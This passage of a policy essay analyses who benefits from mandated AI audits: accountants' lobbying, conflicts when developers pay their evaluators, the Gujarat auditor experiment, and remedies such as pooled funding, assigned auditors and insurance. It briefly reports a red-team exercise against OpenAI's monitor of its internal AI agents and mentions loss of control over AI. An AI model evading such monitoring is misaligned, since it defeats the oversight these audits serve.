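These rules mostly help the public identify an auditor and complain about it, and a competent new firm could meet them fairly easily. The fee is a bigger concern, although AB 1405 limits it to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. In August 2025 the California Senate Committee on Appropriations reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover all of that, each auditor would pay $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 registered, or $100,000 to $200,000 if only 50 did. KPMG could easily afford the higher fee, but it could keep a small specialist out of California. The agency doesn't have to recover the full cost from auditors, so the actual fee could be much lower.

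### The accountants' campaign

The first objection from accountancy came from the California Board of Accountancy, the state agency that licenses accountants. It told legislators in 2025 that AB 1405 would probably create inconsistencies in who could perform AI audits and how. It also expected overlapping oversight, and extra costs if two agencies had to coordinate. An accountant who audited an AI system would indeed have answered to both the Board and the new registry.

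CalCPA, which represents California's certified public accountants, set out its position in a 2026 lobbying paper, *Building Trust in Emerging Systems*. It asks policymakers to build on accountants' "proven assurance framework" when they write audit rules for AI and for companies' sustainability reports. It also urges them not to admit providers who lack comparable independence, professional standards and regulatory oversight. CalCPA calls the framework "plug-and-play" and tells legislators that California already has a model of trust and doesn't need a new one.

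CalCPA doesn't ask for compulsory AI audits in the paper, and it warns against moving too quickly while standards are still developing. An early mandate would bring in audit fees sooner, but accountants may gain more from a later one, because many accounting firms are still working out how to offer AI assurance and the first contracts might otherwise go to specialists. The warning could also just be good advice. Either way, CalCPA was lobbying over who should do the audits, as Stigler's account of occupational licensing would predict.

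Accountants gained a formal role in SB 813 and then partly lost it. The June version of the bill gave one of the commission's seven seats to the president of the Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, or to that person's nominee. The July amendments instead gave the seat to a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". The seat disappeared when legislators dropped the commission, but several other provisions remained.

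| Provision useful to accountants | Bill | In the signed law? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission seat for an accountant with AI assurance experience | SB 813 | No |
| Accountants named among the groups the state must consult | SB 813 | No, but AI auditors and standard-setters are named |
| State must consider standards from auditing and assurance organisations | SB 813 | Yes |
| State must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable | SB 813 | Yes |
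| Audit reports written for similar requirements can be reused | SB 813 | Yes, where practicable |
| Accountants' own professional standards satisfy the rules on reports and independence | AB 1405 | Yes |
| The Board of Accountancy investigates violations by accountants | AB 1405 | Yes |

The two provisions in AB 1405 are the most valuable. Accountants must still register, but a licensed accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting the law's detailed rules on audit reports if the report covers the required subjects and follows the profession's standards. The same applies to the rules on independence and integrity. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the Board, which investigates under its existing procedures.

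The exemption on independence also lets accountants follow their own profession's rules to satisfy the duty to assign staff with the right expertise and the duty to follow any further professional standards that the agency adopts. If the agency decided in 2030 that registered auditors must know how to test a model's safeguards, an accountant could apparently comply by following the accountancy profession's rules instead. Those rules require competence and due care, but a board that regulates accountants would investigate whether an accountant had enough technical knowledge of AI.

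There are good public-interest reasons for some of this. Accountants already work under enforceable rules, and an accountant who breaks them can lose a licence that matters far more than a place on an AI registry. Making accountants follow a second, similar set of independence rules would add cost without making anyone safer. The argument is much weaker for technical expertise, because an accountancy licence is not evidence that its holder understands frontier models.

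The exemption also names only accountants, so a certification body whose accreditor imposes strict independence rules gets no equivalent. The legislature could have avoided duplication just as well by letting the agency exempt any group with equally strong standards and discipline. Like the scrubber requirement in the Clean Air Act, the provision favours one way of achieving a goal over others that might have worked. The advantage is smaller, though, because AB 1405 doesn't reserve any audits for accountants, and a specialist can register and compete for the same clients.

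Accountants fit the bootlegger role here better than specialist AI auditors do on the four-part test. Their association lobbied and made a public-interest argument, and parts of the law favour its members beyond what safety seems to require. They fit least well on income, because they depend less on AI law than many specialists do. CalCPA's paper doesn't prove that CalCPA's lobbying produced the exemption, and the Board's objections may have been enough to produce the terms in AB 1405.

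### Certifiers and minimum qualifications

Certifiers want recognition for a different credential. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, wants the companies that signed the White House accord to adopt minimum qualifications for assessors. She also proposes transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

She is less protective of one profession than CalCPA is. She writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. A rule based on this reasoning would favour mixed teams, which both accounting firms and evaluators could assemble by hiring or subcontracting.

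The individual proposals would affect competition differently. An honest newcomer could easily publish its methods and disclose its relationships, which would help readers judge its audits. Minimum qualifications would exclude some firms, and whether that helps the public depends on what the qualifications are. Accreditation is the proposal that most obviously benefits Schellman, which is already accredited for ISO 42001. If a law required that particular accreditation for auditing frontier models, it would shut out model-testing specialists for lacking accreditation to a management standard. Desai doesn't ask for this, and she warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers, which a firm interested only in higher fees would have little reason to mention.

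She praises the joint product from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC as a step towards more rigorous assessment, partly because it includes quarterly retesting of AI agents. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC approved, so it has a commercial interest in the product's success. Quarterly retesting would also bring in more work than an annual check, although it makes sense for software that changes every few weeks.

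### Federal proposals with and without a licence

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draft has the strongest entry rule. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee the IVOs that frontier developers would have to hire. Only licensed IVOs could do this compulsory work. The Center would set their qualifications and standards of practice, and could suspend or revoke a licence.

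Such a licence might protect the public well if the director could tell which methods find dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, applicants with long manuals and experienced lawyers could have an advantage over better testers. The first applicants might also influence the standard for later ones, since they would propose their own methods and the director would have few others to compare them with.

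Anthropic chose a weaker rule in its draft federal bill, which it circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). They would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. They would not need a licence (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

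In June Anthropic published a policy framework that recommended "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators". It also recommended published standards and funding for new evaluation groups. An Anthropic spokesperson said in October that the draft bill represented the framework's proposals. The two documents don't strictly conflict, because the framework recommended only exploring a licence, but the draft bill is weaker on licensing.

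Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft reads as though the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. That criticism is mainly about how hard it would be for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. But Anthropic does have a commercial reason to prefer open entry for evaluators, because a developer that has to buy evaluations benefits from a wide choice of sellers and lower fees. Stigler expected large employers to resist licensing for the same reason. Licensing could also do harm, however, in a field with few capable evaluators, by excluding some of them or discouraging non-profits from applying. We can't tell from the draft alone which consideration mattered more to Anthropic.

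| Law or proposal | Entry rule | Who could do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Competence and independence, with no licence or register | Any firm that meets the Act's conditions |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration from 2029 | Any firm that registers and follows the rules |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation | Anyone, but only designated firms are IVOs |
| Great American AI Act draft | Federal licence | Licensed IVOs only |
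| Anthropic's draft | Federal registration | Registered evaluators, without a licence |

In their letter against AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups in California insisted that auditors should be independent professionals with "appropriate certification" and face real penalties for misconduct. Those conditions would shrink the supply of auditors and raise fees for the groups' own members, so the groups seemed at first to want the opposite of what Stigler would predict. But no such AI auditing credential existed yet, so the demand also worked as an argument for delay.

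Their response to SB 813 partly supports that suspicion. TechNet had signed the letter asking for a recognised profession, but it opposed the July version of the bill, which tried to help create one by offering a public process for setting standards and designating qualified auditors. TechNet objected that different state standards could conflict with one another and with international ones, which is a real problem for companies that operate nationally.

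### The missing profession in Illinois

Illinois ordered audits of AI developers without requiring the auditors to hold a licence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act requires an auditor to work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant competence and share no financial interest with the developer. No board admits people to the occupation or expels them from it.

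They see gaps in each kind of candidate. Large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against its stated controls, but they have to add knowledge of frontier models to that method. Specialist evaluators have the technical knowledge, but they test models and don't usually issue formal opinions on compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers. The column treats these as forbidden under the Act, but the ban it describes applies to shared financial interests, which not every research relationship involves.

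The objection is right that AI auditing lacks the institutions of a profession, but it overstates how much this limits the ability to audit. An accounting firm that hires an evaluator as a subcontractor could probably do a competent audit in 2028, even if neither belongs to an AI auditing profession. Two co-founders of AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company, wrote the column, and they have a stake in the answer. They call for the standards, peer review and accreditation that would turn firms like theirs into a recognised profession.

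As the column tells it, two of its three historical examples began with a way to measure quality rather than a licence, and trust in the inspectors followed. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had set standard grades for grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. In the third example, the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, a legislature decided who was qualified to audit. If measurement usually comes first, licensing AI auditors would be premature until they can reliably measure what they certify.

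The risk of waiting is that a developer could hire a weak auditor in the meantime. Illinois tries to prevent this partly through disclosure, by requiring the developer to publish a summary of each audit's findings. Other experts can then criticise a poor audit if the developer publishes enough detail for them to judge it. Disclosure keeps the market open to new firms, but it can only expose a bad audit after the developer has relied on it.

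Requiring a strict licence from the first audits onward would favour the firms that could meet written criteria soonest. These are probably accountants and established certifiers, which already have manuals, quality reviewers and disciplinary rules. Evaluators that are better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model might take longer to qualify. The column's description of the field suggests that such a licence could exclude the people with the scarcest skill.

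California's voluntary designation could fill part of the gap. Its criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. A developer that needs to show its auditor is competent might prefer a firm with California's designation, which would then have commercial value in Illinois even though the state doesn't require it. But the first audits may well start before California has designated anyone, so they will be an early test of open entry. If specialists and start-ups produce reports as useful as the accountants', it will be hard to justify reserving the work for licence-holders.

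## What changes when the tested company chooses and pays the tester

The Illinois Act leaves each developer to hire its own auditor, and the main federal proposals would let developers pick their own IVOs. Under this client-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays the firm that examines it, auditors have two interests that can conflict. As a group, they earn more when a law makes more companies buy audits. But each auditor also wants its clients to rehire it, and a company has little reason to rehire a firm that has just criticised it in public.

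An auditor could therefore campaign for a demanding law and then write lenient reports under it. Yandle's bootleggers couldn't undermine the Sunday closing laws like this, because the bars closed whatever the bootleggers did. The public benefit of an audit law depends on the auditors' own work, so if their reports are unreliable, companies pay to comply and the public gets little in return.

### Why a strict law can produce lenient reports

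An auditor that cares only about money gains from softening a report when:

**future fees kept by pleasing the client > chance of being caught × loss if caught**

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and would normally stay for five more years. If a critical report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, honesty costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor would have to lose more than $30 million on discovery for honesty to pay better. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why even heavy penalties may not deter auditors from softening reports when nobody checks their work.

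An auditor can soften a report without lying, by choosing narrow tests, accepting the company's explanation of a failure or moving an awkward finding to an appendix. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor has to judge whether a developer has "substantially" complied and whether any deviations are "material". An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year may judge generously without realising it.

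Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, but a legal mandate can weaken that reason. A company that buys an audit voluntarily usually wants to convince somebody, such as a corporate customer, so it has little use for a firm known for easy passes. When the law requires the audit, the company needs a report whether or not anybody believes it, and may choose the cheapest one the regulator will accept. All auditors would benefit from a trustworthy profession, but a lenient firm keeps all the clients it wins and bears only part of the damage to the profession's reputation.

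The problem is worse at the frontier because there are few clients. An accounting firm with a thousand clients loses little income when one leaves, but a specialist that works for two developers would lose half its business. It might struggle to replace that income if only six companies need the service. Evaluators also depend on the developer for access to its unreleased models, whereas a financial auditor that loses a client can still work on other companies' accounts.

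### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of hiring auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

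The prices suggested that many auditors were skipping the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $510), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Competition was also driving out reputable auditors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the study's funders, notes that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

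The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to buy audits from private firms. The researchers put 233 of them into a new system at random and left the other 240 in the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. (J-PAL is a research centre that runs randomised trials of policies.) The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

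- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

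Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against the same outside measurements. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking unusual.

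| What the study measured | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that backchecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put below the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

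Plants with assigned auditors also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

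The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over. Plants changed their behaviour in response to honest reports mainly where those reports were likely to lead to serious punishment.

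The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each part needs the others. An auditor might accept higher pay without doing better work if nobody repeats the readings. Backchecks would do little if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

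Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call the numbers "far from definitive". In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that no plant, official or auditor could choose who audited whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed, so they can't bargain over it.

### What carries over to AI

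AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, since any auditor that depends on repeat business has some reason to please its clients. The Gujarat results show that qualifications and limits on repeat audits may not be enough to prevent it. Illinois and California rely heavily on similar safeguards, such as competence requirements, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal from a register.

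Measurement carries over to AI much less well. An engineering college could repeat a chimney reading ten days later with the same kind of instrument. Two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about an AI model because they used different prompts, gave it different tools or had different amounts of time. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests, so it would often be hard to tell a false report from an honest disagreement. A bonus for matching the second evaluator could even discourage good work, since an evaluator that found a danger others had missed would look inaccurate.

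Compliance audits are easier to repeat. A second firm could check whether a developer carried out a test it had promised, or whether its safety staff had the authority described in its framework. The Act's audit duty does not include such a check, but adding one would be cheap. If six developers each buy one Illinois audit a year, repeating 20% of the work would mean roughly one extra audit, or about $1 million at the middle price used earlier.

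Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same readings, but only a few firms can test frontier models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. An auditor may also need months to understand how a large AI developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a company. They also note that a market with few auditors may reward a good reputation more, but they doubt that reputation is enough without public oversight.

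An honest audit also has to have consequences. In Illinois, publicity may partly replace the threat of disconnection used in Gujarat, because an AI developer with large corporate customers has more to lose from a bad report than a dye works does. But if customers and officials ignore the reports, making them more accurate may not make the models safer.

### Evidence from AI testing

Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI evaluators. Most of the evidence is about the terms on which they work, and it is stronger evidence that developers have power over evaluators than that evaluators have softened their findings.

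*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC helped write it, so it draws on first-hand knowledge of the work, but several contributors belong to organisations that could gain from more auditing. It reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each evaluation, covering what the evaluator will test, what access it gets and what it may publish. Outsiders rarely see these terms, so if a published evaluation doesn't mention a particular danger, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing, didn't look or wasn't allowed to say.

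Developers often describe outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but the cards frequently mention evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Google DeepMind often refers to outside testers without naming them. A developer can therefore take credit for independent testing without giving readers enough information to judge it.

Evaluators also have little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some face strict limits on how often they can query a model, or find that the developer has updated it halfway through the test. If the evaluator doesn't have time to find much, the developer has no need to ask for a lenient report. Tight deadlines can have innocent causes, such as a race to release a product before a rival, but they still limit what the test can reveal.

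Because developers decide who gets access next time, evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could get them excluded. This applies even to METR, which doesn't charge developers. Paying evaluators from another source would remove the fee as a reason to be lenient, but they would still depend on developers for access.

METR's recent publications suggest that this pressure can be resisted. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In earlier work, it read an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the developer's deletions were reasonable. These are useful precedents,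 but METR is unusual in taking no fees, and readers can't tell from published work what developers kept out of other reports.

An evaluator that takes no company money can still have a conflict of interest if its staff own shares in the companies it tests. Someone who leaves a developer to work for an evaluator may still own stock in the old employer. If that person holds $1 million of stock and a damaging report cuts the price by 5%, they lose $50,000. The evaluator can solve this by making staff sell their shares or keeping them off the relevant evaluation. A rule that only bans corporate donations would not remove the conflict. The Illinois Act addresses it by forbidding shared financial interests and requiring the audit report to disclose staff conflicts.

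Developers prefer to keep some discretion over outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, says third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". This is reasonable technical advice, since not every model needs every test, but a developer that also decides which contexts are appropriate can avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it.

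Some campaigners for much stricter limits on AI think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that it can protect the public only if a law stops companies from releasing models that fail, and that no such law exists. They also object that it reverses the burden of proof, because developers may carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous. They add that evaluators depend on developers for access and make those developers look respectable.

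Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators find it easier to require tests once somebody knows how to carry them out. They compare it to American drug regulation, which built up over decades before a 1962 law made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. They also think close ties between evaluators and developers are partly unavoidable, because so few people have the necessary expertise. Illinois offers some support for both sides, since its legislators turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty but gave the auditor no power to stop a release.

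### Changing who chooses and who pays

Most proposals for making testers more independent change who selects them, where their money comes from, or both, and each proposal also gives someone a new interest to protect.

| Remedy | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | New interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and cooling-off rules | Developer | Developer | Established testers may want rules that newcomers find hard to meet |
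| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly, donors or taxpayers | Testers want to please the managers |
| Assigned auditors | Regulator or lottery | Developer, at a fixed price | Auditors want a higher price and a short list of rivals |
| Government testers | Government | Taxpayers | The agency wants a larger budget and political support |
| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Private regulators compete for developers |
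| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurers want the mandate, and want to avoid the losses they cover |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers. These rules would be fairly cheap, and standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for the most agreeable auditor. But the developer would still pay the auditor, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Cooling-off periods could also leave a field with only a few hundred specialists short of staff. If 10% of them moved each year and had to wait twelve months, a tenth of the workforce would be idle at any time.

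Evaluators have started to agree on standards. METR, Transluce, the research organisation RAND and five other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has issued its first standard, AEF-1. Shared standards can help evaluators bargain with developers. A single evaluator that insists on the right to publish may lose the job to a less demanding rival, but a developer has fewer alternatives if most evaluators insist on it. However, AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer can still hire a firm that hasn't adopted it.

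A stronger proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would raise the chance of catching a softened report, much as backchecks did in Gujarat. It would need its own staff and access to developers' confidential records, since it couldn't judge an audit properly from the published summary.

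### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start it by convening its founding members and providing the first money. An evaluator would then have less reason to fear losing any one client, but it might still hesitate to offend the developers as a group, since they could stop contributing. The fund would be more independent if the payments were compulsory and its managers did not answer to the companies.

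A small levy on developers could pay for the audits. Six developers at the Illinois revenue threshold would have combined revenue of at least $3 billion a year, so a 0.2% levy would raise at least $6 million, the middle estimate for the cost of all the Illinois audits. The biggest developers earn much more than the threshold, so a smaller percentage would be enough.

Donors and taxpayers can also pay into the pool. Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far, but Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and too small to support a large industry. An evaluator whose donors give because they fear AI may also find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. Client fees create the opposite bias, and a mixture of funders might limit both.

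A regulator could instead assign the auditors and set the fee, as Gujarat now does. This is the only remedy here with direct experimental evidence, though that evidence comes from a different industry, where the remedy was combined with backchecks (repeat measurements). The auditor could no longer win work by being lenient, but could still take a bribe or do as little as possible, so the backchecks matter.

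Assignment would also change what auditors lobby for. They would have less reason to court individual developers and more reason to press the regulator for a generous fee and strict limits on who can join the list. As in the earlier example of four licensed firms sharing six audits, any rise in the fee would go to the firms on the list, and no competitor could undercut it. Assignment may therefore make auditors more honest while also making them lobby harder for rules that benefit them.

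### Government testers

A government agency that tests models itself doesn't depend on fees from the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to examine each large developer from the outset and decide whether its safety framework is adequate. Under this plan, accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Private auditors would earn little at first, and that might never change.

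Government testing depends on staff and legal powers. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a model's release. Under the proposal, the Center could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. A developer would therefore lose little by waiting for an understaffed agency to run out of time. Governments can build testing capacity, as Britain has with its AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

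Officials have their own reasons to be lenient or severe. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may discourage its testers from delaying a product, while an agency that wants a bigger budget may stress the danger. Some testers may also hope to work for a developer later.

In a second trial in Gujarat, retired regulatory staff carried out extra government inspections, raising the number from about two to four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results in the report by Duflo and colleagues. The researchers think this was because punishment was still several steps away from the inspection, which suggests that removing the client's fee is not enough if a bad result has no consequences.

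### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, the Fathom adviser, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will understand the technology better than officials do and update their rules faster.

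The licensed IVOs in the *FRONTIER Act* are one version of this idea. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a 2026 Connecticut law that sets up a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Certification under the scheme is meant to help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would still typically select and pay their examiners. Competition might lead private regulators to find cheaper ways to make AI safe, but it might also lead them to offer easier terms. The government is supposed to prevent this by removing licences from regulators that do badly. That could work for common harms, because officials could compare how often each regulator's clients cause accidents. Judging regulators this way is much harder for catastrophes, because even if a lenient regulator let the yearly risk rise from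 0.5% to 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years.

Fathom partly accepts this point. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it says that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks, and it leaves open whether there should be just one IVO. A single IVO would stop companies from shopping for a lenient examiner, but as a monopoly it would face little risk of losing work.

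The same essay calls for compulsory participation where the danger is catastrophic, such as major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, which goes further than the voluntary scheme Fathom promoted in California. Because Fathom once hoped to earn fees as a certifier, its public request for mandatory verification strengthens the case for calling it a bootlegger. The case would be stronger still if Fathom continues to plan on selling certification.

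### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance, an idea the Institute for Law & AI has also published. The insurer would have to estimate how likely a developer was to cause harm, and it would risk its own money if it accepted a worthless safety report. It would therefore have a reason to hire a demanding tester and to charge careless developers higher premiums.

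An insurer may have more reason to prevent harm than its customer does. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets much more of it. Similarly, a company that insured several AI developers would gain by warning all of them about a weakness it found in one.

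This incentive stops at the policy limit. AIUC's cover of up to $50 million would pay for at most 5% of a catastrophe causing $1 billion in damage, the financial threshold in the Illinois Act. An insurer would still want to avoid losing $50 million, but it would have no direct financial reason to care whether the rest of the damage was $950 million or $100 billion. To extend the incentive to larger losses, the law would have to require much larger policies, which private insurers might refuse to sell.

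Trout (2024) proposed a way around this, in which the government runs a disaster insurance programme and charges developers a fee for each large training run that reflects its risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, which is easy to measure. But if the fee depends only on computing power, a developer can't reduce it by being more careful. Officials would also face political pressure over the price, as they do with any public levy.

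Private insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to restrict their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says cyber insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

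Insurers therefore need reliable testers before they can price the risk. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for the *FRONTIER Act* on the grounds that independent verification would give insurers the trusted information they lack. If that is right, a system of compulsory insurance would still need testers, but their customers would be insurers, who lose money when testers miss something.

A law requiring developers to buy insurance would also create new beneficiaries. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. All three have worked for AIUC, which could gain customers for both its policies and its certificates under such a law.

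## What earlier audit requirements did for auditors and for the public

Compulsory outside checks are older than AI, and auditors have earned very different amounts from them. In a large sample of American manufacturers, audit fees rose by 86% in the year that auditors first had to examine companies' financial controls. New York City's rule on hiring software had led to only 44 published reports after 16 months. The history of these older rules also shows whether the firms selling the checks campaigned for them and whether the public got what legislators had promised.

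### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study based at Cornell University. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion must buy a yearly audit, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the tool. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

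The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

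In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

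These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

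Employers also had a financial reason to stay out of scope. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. An unposted audit earns the auditor a fee but does nothing for job seekers. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

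The audits that employers did publish may therefore make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Of the eleven auditors involved, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy, each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. Specialists had won most of this market, but it was very small. At an assumed price of $25,000 per report, all 44 would have brought in $1.1 million over 16 months. Unpublished audits would add to that. Repeat business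 was also weaker than an annual requirement implies, since the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

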